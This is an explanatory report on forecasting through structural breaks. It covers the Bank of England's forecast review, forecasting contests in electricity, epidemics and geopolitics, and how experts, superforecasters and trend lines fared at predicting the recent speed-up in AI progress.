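Human judgment and additional models improved accuracy most for estimates of current conditions and for year-ahead forecasts of growth and wages. For inflation two and three years ahead, the unadjusted model was slightly more accurate, though the Bank regards the two sets of forecasts as broadly similar.

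The comparison is probably a little unfair to the human forecasters. The staff used the 2025 version of COMPASS, whose treatment of energy they had improved in light of the surge, so the committee had a worse model to work with in 2021. Beyond the current quarter, COMPASS also started from the staff's own short-term forecasts. On the other hand, the difference includes the contribution of dozens of smaller models. It also combines all the judgments, so the ratio cannot be used to distinguish a useful judgment about wages from a useless one about gas prices.

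### What the Bank has changed

The committee no longer publishes its "best collective judgement". The staff now propose a central forecast, which a majority of the committee must accept as a reasonable baseline. The staff also add alternative scenarios, such as one in which inflation lasts longer. These make it easier for the committee to take a possible break seriously before it is sure of one, because members do not have to abandon the main forecast to do so.

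The Bank has also changed how it models energy, revised its policy models so that interest rates take effect faster, built a new model of world export prices, and begun to review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. Most of these changes repair relationships that failed in the last shock, so they should help if the next one is similar.

Bernanke's more general advice about learning from errors was that the staff should pick out large errors that surprises in energy prices or interest rates cannot explain, and ask with the committee whether the model, the judgments or the economy had changed. The Bank had already begun this kind of work. Kanngiesser and Willems, two of its economists, examined its errors from 2011 to 2024 and found that its inflation forecasts were unbiased on average. But their method suggested that the Bank had underestimated how strongly wage growth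 feeds into prices two to three years later, which mattered a lot when wages began rising quickly.

The Bank plans to publish an evaluation regularly, and Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) describe the software behind it in *Learning from forecast errors*. The code, the past forecasts and the data as they stood at each date are public. Outsiders can therefore test a broken-trend rule, or any other method, on the data available to forecasters at the time. They can also commit to a rule now and score it on future forecasts.

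## Forecasting contests that ran through sudden change

In a public forecasting contest, the organisers collect every forecast before anyone knows the outcome and score them all by one rule, so nobody can drop a bad forecast or choose a more favourable error measure afterwards. Some organisers also register their plans in advance, as in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which gathered forecasts from thirteen teams over ten weeks in late 2020. But organisers set the dates without knowing when a structural break will occur, so a contest may fall in a quiet year and provide little evidence about forecasting through a break.

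### The M competitions

Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run the best-known forecasting contests since 1982. The first, the M-Competition, covered 1,001 series. In most of the contests, the organisers gave out past figures without saying what they described, which allows a fair comparison of statistical methods but leaves people with no outside knowledge to use. In a 1986 laboratory study, *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, two groups of people forecast 68 of the monthly series by judgment. Averaging their forecasts with each other or with exponential smoothing was more accurate than using single forecasts.

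*The M2-competition* (1993) was a reply to critics who objected that real forecasters know things about the business, such as a machine breakdown or a coming strike at a competitor. It used 29 series, 23 from four companies and six about the wider economy, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M2 competition*, a summary by the organisers. Forecasters could add their own judgment to a statistical method and ask the companies questions. They were hardly more accurate, if at all, than the methods in the first contest.

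Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, doubt that M2 gave judgment a fair chance, because the organisers multiplied the companies' figures by a secret constant. But a constant leaves percentage changes intact, so a forecaster who heard about a strike could still have raised a forecast by a fifth. The small number of series is a bigger problem. If three of the 29 series had a strike or a breakdown, a large gain in accuracy on those three would barely move the average.

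M6 ran live on financial markets from March 2022 to early 2023. Every four weeks, teams gave the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would finish in each fifth of the group when ranked by return. A perfect forecast scores zero, and the benchmark, which always gave each fifth 20 per cent, scores 0.16. The rule heavily penalises unfounded confidence, since a team that knew nothing and always put 100 per cent on the top fifth would average 0.40.

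Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 beat the benchmark over the twelve rounds, and only three beat it in every round. If a team submitted nothing new, its previous forecast carried over, and by the last round only 28 per cent of forecasts were new. All five winners of forecasting prizes updated in every round, but across all teams the number of updates had little to do with accuracy.

M6 ran through sudden change, since Russia invaded Ukraine days before the first round and interest rates rose fast during the year. But a fall in the whole market doesn't change how the assets rank, and the leaderboard mixes teams that relied on software with teams that relied on hunches. The results are good evidence that the task was hard, but they don't reliably show which kind of team copes better with a break.

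### Electricity after the lockdowns

Lockdowns in March 2020 changed how much electricity cities used and at what hours. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (2022) describes a contest that Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues organised to find forecasting methods that could cope with such changes. On each of 30 days, teams forecast a city's demand for every hour of the next day, 720 forecasts in total, and then received the latest actual figures. The contest drew 239 registrations; 37 teams started and 20 finished. The benchmark copied the latest complete day of the same type, so its forecast for a Sunday was the previous Sunday's demand.

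Only nine teams were clearly more accurate than the benchmark. The top five had errors 20 to 30 per cent lower, and the next four had errors at most 10 per cent lower. The leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists a mean absolute error of 10.84 megawatts for the winners, 11.85 for second place and 11.89 for third. Average demand was about 1,100 megawatts.

The scored days ran from 18 January to 16 February 2021, ten months after the break, and entrants could train on the months in between. The contest therefore tested how well methods had recovered, not how they performed in the first weeks after the break. Entrants made their forecasts in March and April 2021, after the scored days had passed. The organisers kept the city's name secret and banned outside data, so any manual corrections had to be based on the figures provided rather than news.

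The top teams all used adaptive models, which they updated or retrained on the latest days. Three of the best four combined many models, weighting them by recent performance, including the third-placed entry, *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021). *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry, which started from ordinary models and let their coefficients drift from day to day using a Kalman filter, which adjusts the estimates a little after each new observation. The speed of this drift is a setting, like the weight in exponential smoothing. The table gives the mean absolute error in megawatts over the scored days. All the versions also include a small correction for the errors of the last 24 hours.

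| Treatment of new data | Autoregression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients frozen at the start of 2020 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Drift at a speed fitted to data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, plus a one-off jump on 1 March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Faster drift, with the speed set from 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
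| Speed of drift learned along the way | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

Adaptation halved the linear model's error but barely changed that of the autoregression, which already followed recent demand. The third row includes human knowledge of the date of the break. Using that date improved three of the four models by about a megawatt each and made the fourth worse. For the linear and additive models, faster drift worked better than using the date. De Vilmarest and Goude warn that faster drift had not been the best setting on earlier data, so nobody could have been sure of choosing it beforehand.

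Their manual corrections raised their error by only 3 per cent, from 10.51 to 10.84, and they still won by a comfortable margin. They had begun with an automatic combination of models and kept altering it during the month. For 8 February they relied on a single model because it had been by far their best over the previous week. For 5 February they cut the midday forecast by about 4 per cent because demand had been unusually low on that date in each of the last three years. They also mixed in a simple benchmark for two days and then removed it. They wrote afterwards that they "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness." Although they were specialists with daily feedback, they reacted to a few days of results in much the same way as the students in the urn experiments.

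Their judgment was more useful before the scoring began. They suspected that nobody had statistically corrected the weather forecasts supplied with the data, because each day's errors resembled those of the day before. A simple correction cut the average error in the temperature forecasts from 3.0 to 1.7 degrees.

### Cases, deaths and turning points

Entrants to the epidemic contests could read the news. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) built a website where volunteers forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Between October 2020 and March 2021, 32 people took part, 17 of whom called themselves experts. Most took part only once, and the crowd forecast for a typical week combined forecasts from only six people. Bosse and colleagues compared it with the median forecast of the models, five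 on average, that other research groups had submitted to a public collection called the Forecast Hub. They used the weighted interval score, which extends absolute error to forecasts that give a range of outcomes, with lower scores being better.

Two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 11 per cent lower (better) than the Hub's for cases but 26 per cent higher (worse) for deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model that gets the delay right can predict many deaths from infections that have already happened. New cases depend on what governments and the public do next, which is harder to model. However, the crowd was badly overconfident about cases. Its 90 per cent ranges contained the outcome 55 per cent of the time two weeks ahead and 38 per cent four weeks ahead.

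The scored period included a sharp turn in German cases, which had been climbing through October and began to fall in November, after the government had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened testing rules on the 11th. Nobody forecast the turn, and the crowd and the Hub both went from forecasting too low to forecasting too high. A model that assumed the current rate of spread would continue did worst, with forecasts far above the actual figures. Once cases had turned, the crowd adjusted fastest in both Germany and Poland, and the Hub's combination of models was the slowest in Germany. Bosse and colleagues think the volunteers may have known about the lockdown and the testing rules. If so, the announcement, like the notice about the discount store, gave the direction of the change but not its size.

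The death forecasts cover only the weeks from mid-December, after that turn, so the case and death results come from different periods. Scoring the case forecasts over the later weeks alone gave broadly the same ranking. For deaths, the models did better at turning points. The Hub predicted the December peak in Poland quite well, but the crowd did not. In Germany, every method forecast that deaths would start falling in early January, two or three weeks too soon. When deaths did not fall, the crowd overcorrected and forecast too many.

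The sample is small, with about 42 two-week-ahead case forecasts, one for each country and week, and a handful of large errors dominate the average. The volunteers could also consult computer models, so their forecasts were not purely human.

The British sequel, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), collected 535 forecasts from 90 participants over thirteen weeks from May to August 2021. The researchers made 22 per cent of the forecasts. Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly. They could also forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects, and have software convert it into cases and deaths. The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead relative to a European version of the Hub, so values below 1 mean that people did better. The "log" columns score the logarithms of the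 figures, which measures errors in proportion to the size of the outbreak.

| | Cases | Cases (log) | Deaths | Deaths (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Forecasts through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| All forecasts combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

For cases, the best-scoring method depends on whether errors are measured in raw counts or logarithms. Forecasting 300,000 when the answer is 200,000 is an error of 100,000, five times as large as forecasting 20,000 when the answer is 40,000. In logarithms the second error is larger, 0.69 against 0.41. Scores on raw counts therefore mostly reflect the weeks around the peak of 17 July, especially the forecasts made on 19 July for the end of that month. Every method overshot that peak and was much too high for three weeks. The Hub overshot less, but any method that always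 forecasts low will do well just after a peak, and the Hub's forecasts had been lower than the crowd's throughout, including the weeks when cases were rising and low forecasts were wrong.

News may have misled people here. The government lifted the last restrictions on 19 July, two days after cases had peaked, and anyone reasoning from that decision would have expected more infections.

The death forecasts came closer to testing a structural break. Vaccination had spread, the Delta variant was taking over and infections had shifted towards younger people, so the share of cases that ended in death was probably changing fast. The software that converted reproduction numbers into deaths used a fixed ratio, and participants could neither change it nor see the death forecast it produced. The resulting forecasts had twice the Hub's error. When people forecast deaths directly, they did slightly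 better than the Hub. But most methods, including the human forecasts, predicted that deaths would fall after the July peak in cases, as they had after earlier peaks, and deaths kept rising slowly.

Earlier work on other diseases does not support the idea that people forecast best when a situation is new. Bosse and colleagues cite a study by Farrow and others in which people beat computer models on two American flu seasons, with plenty of past seasons to go by. People did slightly worse than the models on a 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a disease largely new to the Americas.

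### Base rates and causes

Entrants in event tournaments give probabilities for single outcomes, such as whether a leader will leave office by a certain date. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 per cent forecast of something that happens scores 0.09, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

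The largest body of evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, named its most accurate members superforecasters. It trained people to begin with a base rate, which is how often the event happened in a comparison class of similar past cases. They also learned to look at what was particular to the case, such as who the key players were and what they wanted.

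Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to grade 55,463 explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning. The project's members, superforecasters and others, had written the explanations alongside their forecasts. Causal reasoning appeared in 77 per cent of the explanations, and statistical reasoning, which includes base rates, in 19 per cent. A combined grade correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a person's accuracy over a season. The grades were better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best.

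Forecasters who oversimplified or relied on gut feeling tended to be less accurate, as did those who reasoned only from the details of the case, which psychologists call the inside view. Those who used concrete facts or paid attention to timing tended to be more accurate. No analytical pattern, including causal and statistical reasoning, was associated with lower accuracy. The practical lesson for ordinary questions is to start from a base rate and adjust it for causes.

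That lesson needs care after a break, because the base rate, like the coffee shop's four-week average, describes the old conditions. A forecaster has to reason about causes to see that the comparison class no longer fits. The evidence on revisions needs the same care. Accurate forecasters changed their probabilities in smaller steps, and step size was about as good a sign of skill as the graded explanations were. Bernanke criticised the same habit at the Bank of England. Small steps worked well over four seasons of mostly ordinary questions, but the correlations do not separate out the questions on which a large step would have been right.

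A person's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, a stronger correlation than for any other indicator in the study. An organisation can therefore use past records to identify good forecasters, but only for the kinds of question those records cover.

### Giving a crowd machine forecasts

IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether machine forecasts would improve a crowd's. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe SAGE, their entry in the round that ran from April to November 2019. The round covered 398 questions on politics, economics, health and science, including the price of petrol in Nairobi. The 547 people on SAGE and 538 in a separate control group together made about 153,000 forecasts.

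SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.307, about 10 per cent lower than the control group's best of 0.340. These scores run from 0 to 2, so they are not comparable with the yes-or-no scores above. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the result in steps and found that a better way of combining people's forecasts accounted for 31 per cent of the margin. Adding SAGE's own forecasters to the control group's raised that to 97 per cent, and adding the machine forecasts accounted for the remaining 3 per cent. SAGE's best method therefore used both groups of people, and some of its advantage must come from having twice as many forecasters.

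SAGE researchers randomly assigned people to see historical data alone, the data plus a statistical model's forecast, or both with the option to adjust the model. The combined forecasts of people who saw a model's output were about 6 per cent better than those of people who did not, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Among individuals, only the skilled benefited. In every SAGE group, the average participant did slightly worse than the average participant in the control group, which had neither charts nor models. People seldom adjusted the model, so the option to do so, which had reduced algorithm aversion in the laboratory, made little difference in SAGE.

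On 153 questions with statistical model forecasts, the models beat the average person and came slightly behind the best combination of people. People and models tended to do well on different questions, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3. But the researchers found no feature of a question that reliably predicted which would do better. Many of the models' worst forecasts came from faulty data, for instance when a source had revised its past figures, and someone who checked the source could have caught those errors.

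The round ended a few weeks before the first reports of COVID-19. Some of the 398 questions may have involved a structural break, but the scores are averages over all of them. Benjamin and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether human judgment could help spot the shifts that make statistical models inaccurate.

### Language models against superforecasters

Language models can now enter event tournaments, but their early results were poor. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 Schoenegger and Park found GPT-4 no better than answering 50 per cent to every question in a live tournament. In 2024, on ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, superforecasters scored 0.096 on the yes-or-no Brier score, where lower is better, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best models scored 0.122 when shown the crowd's forecasts on questions taken from prediction markets,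 and 0.136 without them.

A system built on language models caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2025, with scores statistically indistinguishable from theirs (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). The superforecaster score in the table is the median of about eight people on each question, which is harder to beat than one person.

| ForecastBench question set | Superforecasters | Best earlier language model |
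|---|---|---|
| Market questions | 0.074 | 0.107 |
| 21 July set | 0.111 | 0.133 |
| 14 August set | 0.115 | 0.145 |

The report on the system also calls ForecastBench a relatively easy test, and a tie on a few hundred questions could hide a real difference in either direction. Still, models have improved a great deal in the year since, so there is little reason to assume that superforecasters still lead on such questions.

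*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a contest between AI systems and people run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. The AI systems first compete on about 300 questions, and then a combination of the best ones faces a group of around ten expert forecasters on about 100 questions.

None of these averages shows who forecasts better when past frequencies no longer hold. Suppose 100 yes-or-no questions concern a kind of event that used to happen one time in ten. After a break, that rate still holds for 95 of them, but the other five events are certain to happen. A forecaster who answers 10 per cent to every question has an expected score of 0.126. One who recognises the five exceptions and answers 90 per cent to those has an expected score of 0.086. Wrongly answering 90 per cent to seven of the ordinary questions would cancel the whole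 gain.

The difference between 0.126 and 0.086 is slightly larger than superforecasters' 0.033 lead over the best earlier model on market questions. A lead of that size could therefore come entirely from five questions in a hundred, or from slightly better forecasts on all of them. Organisers could find out which by marking in advance the questions whose base rate depends on conditions that have since changed, and scoring those separately.

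## Forecasting AI progress when the trend changes

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on base rates that may no longer hold. Several of the growth rates that forecasters extrapolate increased between 2024 and 2026. Experts, superforecasters, members of the public and the heads of AI companies all recorded numerical forecasts before the change was clear, so these can be compared with one another and, in a few cases, with a trend line.

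### Four lines to extend

The usual baseline forecast for AI is a straight line through past results. Forecasters often draw it through a benchmark index. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and an index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how it built a similar index for mathematics. Each AI model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer is

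1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Forecasters also track the length of tasks that AI can complete. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, the non-profit where she works, rates each software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time.

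The third line is training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 25 per cent, the loss for that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over every word in a long text. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

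The fourth line is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of compute and software improvements. Suppose each normally accounts for half of progress. If software then improves three times as fast while compute grows as before, overall progress doubles in speed, but a forecaster who extrapolates only compute sees no change.

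### Why a faster trend is hard to see

Suppose the longest tasks that AI can do take people 5 hours, and that this length has been doubling every 7 months. If the doubling time then falls to 4 months, the true length *t* months later is 2<sup>*t*/4 − *t*/7</sup>, or 2<sup>3*t*/28</sup>, times what the old trend implies.

| Months after the change | Old trend (hours) | New trend (hours) | New divided by old |
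|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 14.1 | 1.56 |
| 12 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 2.44 |
| 24 | 53.8 | 320.0 | 5.94 |

Measurement error easily hides a 25 per cent gap. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

To see how long detecting a change might take, suppose one new model is released each month and measurements typically differ from the trend by a factor of about 1.4. If a forecaster knows when the trend changed and fits a new line only to the later results, the estimated growth rate will be two standard errors above the old one after about ten results. By then, the old trend will be too low by a factor of two.

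The coffee shop's remedies work less well here. Adding the last error to the forecast moves the line to the latest figure but doesn't change its slope, so the error starts to grow again. Hedging also helps only for a while. If the faster growth rate is right, a forecast that gives the two rates equal weight on a logarithmic scale is still too low by a factor of 2.4 after two years.

### Tasks that people take hours to do

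METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. Its original report mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to 3 to 5 months in 2024, but this was based on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later update.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) had better data but still found the case for a break weak. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and called progress somewhat faster than before "but not much faster". But growth compounds, so a year of doubling every 135 days leaves horizons nearly twice as long as a year of doubling every 210. METR's update then estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months by fitting separate lines to models released since 2024 and to those released in 2025 alone.

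A better fit from adding a second line is, by itself, weak evidence that the trend has changed. A commenter in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that the extra parameter always improves the fit, if only by matching the last data point. The unit of measurement is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly harder for AI. The time horizon of a model improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to grow faster in that range. But this cannot explain the growth from about 5 hours in late 2025 to about 12 in February 2026, because both figures are far above 30 minutes.

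Errors in timing the human experts matter less for the trend than for the horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

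### A test on data the curves had not seen

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test that answers the objection about the extra parameter. It fitted eight curves, ranging from one straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, to the results available up to a given date. It used each curve to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the following six months. A curve whose extra parameter only matches noise does badly on this test.

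Epoch AI ran it on its Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, the mathematics index and an index from a coding test called WeirdML. Progress had sped up on the first three. Two lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep.

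Someone had to know which models belonged on which line, so this baseline already includes human judgment, much like a step variable for the discount store. The test also cannot remove hindsight from the choice of curves, because the analysts knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well but give very different forecasts for 2028.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because software can check the answers. The break may therefore be specific to such tasks, although WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

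Agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a forum essay, argues that the scales of such measures have no natural unit and that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they test. If so, the index and the task horizons could both have sped up because of a shared flaw in measurement.

### Training loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, which have only been pretrained, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next word rose by about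 2 per cent a year before the break and by about 17 per cent a year after it.

Because the old rate is so small, a small error in it would change the ratio of seven a lot. If the true rate had been 0.044 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be three and a half. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives one reason the old rate might be too low. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were and the line would look too flat. The change came too early to cause the fall in 2026.

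Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact. The break could also have occurred because newer models trained on a larger share of code, which would help them on this sample more than on other text.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) accepts that loss fell but offers a less dramatic explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The steep trend would then be a catch-up that will end. If AI is instead speeding up AI research, the trend could continue or steepen. Nine months of data fit both explanations.

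A forecaster who extrapolated loss in 2024 would also have missed the earlier break. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and makes the same point about reinforcement learning, but calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

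### Two companies, two dates

An index of the best model at each date can hide which company is responsible for a change in trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts started in 2024, separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's scores stayed on their old trend until late 2025, then sped up by about the same factor, and Anthropic took the lead. The industry's best score therefore did not double its rate of improvement twice. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

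METR's researchers reached a different view after they gained access to Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that progress there was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before, and they attributed most of the current speed-up to AI doing research work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and that it guessed AI's share of the speed-up was about 80 per cent.

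Here again, the break could be a jump, a change in slope, or both. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope. If Anthropic's internal index now rises by 29 points a year, twice its earlier rate, dprkay's version implies about 24 points a year from here. The two forecasts are close for 2027 but diverge afterwards.

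### How people's forecasts turned out

The most direct comparison of forecasters is an informal one by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

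| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
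| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a programming score of 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

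Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has a stake in the result because he scored his own forecasts along with other people's. But an earlier tournament with fixed questions supports the ranking. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, and 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks, and superforecasters did so by more.

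Company leaders' forecasts look much worse on a stricter test. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as wrong. The four included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site grades each prediction as right or wrong, so one that comes true a year late counts as wrong, whereas Todd measures how late it was. He says that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Five predictions, chosen for their prominence, are too few to show which result is typical.

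### Did judgment beat the trend?

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is the clearest case, because she published both the trend and her adjustment. In January the best model had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up and raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Six weeks later METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by December.

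Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small. An adaptive baseline would have adjusted more. Extending the 135-day doubling time Greenblatt had measured for 2025 gives about 38 hours by the end of 2026, close to the top of her range. Like the students who forecast an unstable demand series, she gave the recent evidence too little weight.

Cotra's reasoning after February is harder to reproduce with a trend line. The old trend implied about 6.4 hours for a model released when Opus 4.6 was. That is within METR's interval, so the measurement alone could not rule out the old trend. But Cotra looked at the tasks and saw that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 that should take people more than 8 hours. She also knew that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and she recognised that METR's test was nearly exhausted and could no longer distinguish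 a strong model from a much stronger one.

Todd's record is similar. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue or revert, and he often forecast halfway between the two. If he thought the two equally likely, that was a sensible hedge, and its failure doesn't show that his odds were wrong. By the end of the year he had moved to the faster trend, and he reports that his forecasts improved. Nobody has yet scored a simple adaptive trend against the panels on the same questions. Judging from these cases, it would probably have beaten most of the individual forecasts, and the people who beat the old trend mostly did so by giving more weight to recent data.

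Some forecasts failed without a structural break. Todd says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Suppose that a model's odds of answering a test question correctly triple every quarter, so its ability rises at a steady pace. Its quarterly scores would be 2, 6, 16, 36, 62, 83 and 94 per cent. A straight line through the first two scores forecasts about 25 per cent for the seventh. Someone who saw the 94 would suspect a dramatic acceleration, but the forecast missed only because it fitted a straight line to an S-shaped curve.

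### What insiders knew

OpenAI's staff could watch their models' loss fall from early 2026, but outsiders didn't see the numbers until November. Outsiders face the same delay with Anthropic, where METR's public report redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI timelines professionally, changed their dates within days of reading the unredacted parts. The most optimistic of them had given an even chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen during 2027.

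Company leaders may have come closer than superforecasters because they had inside information that few others had. But a person who always expects rapid progress would also have scored well in a period of rapid progress, whatever they knew. None of the scorecards separates these two explanations. Doing so would require checking whether leaders were more accurate on matters that their private data covered, such as next year's benchmark scores, than on matters where they had no special access, such as employment.

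Even with private data, a company also has trouble forecasting how large a change will be. It can tell from the loss that its next model will be stronger, but not what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

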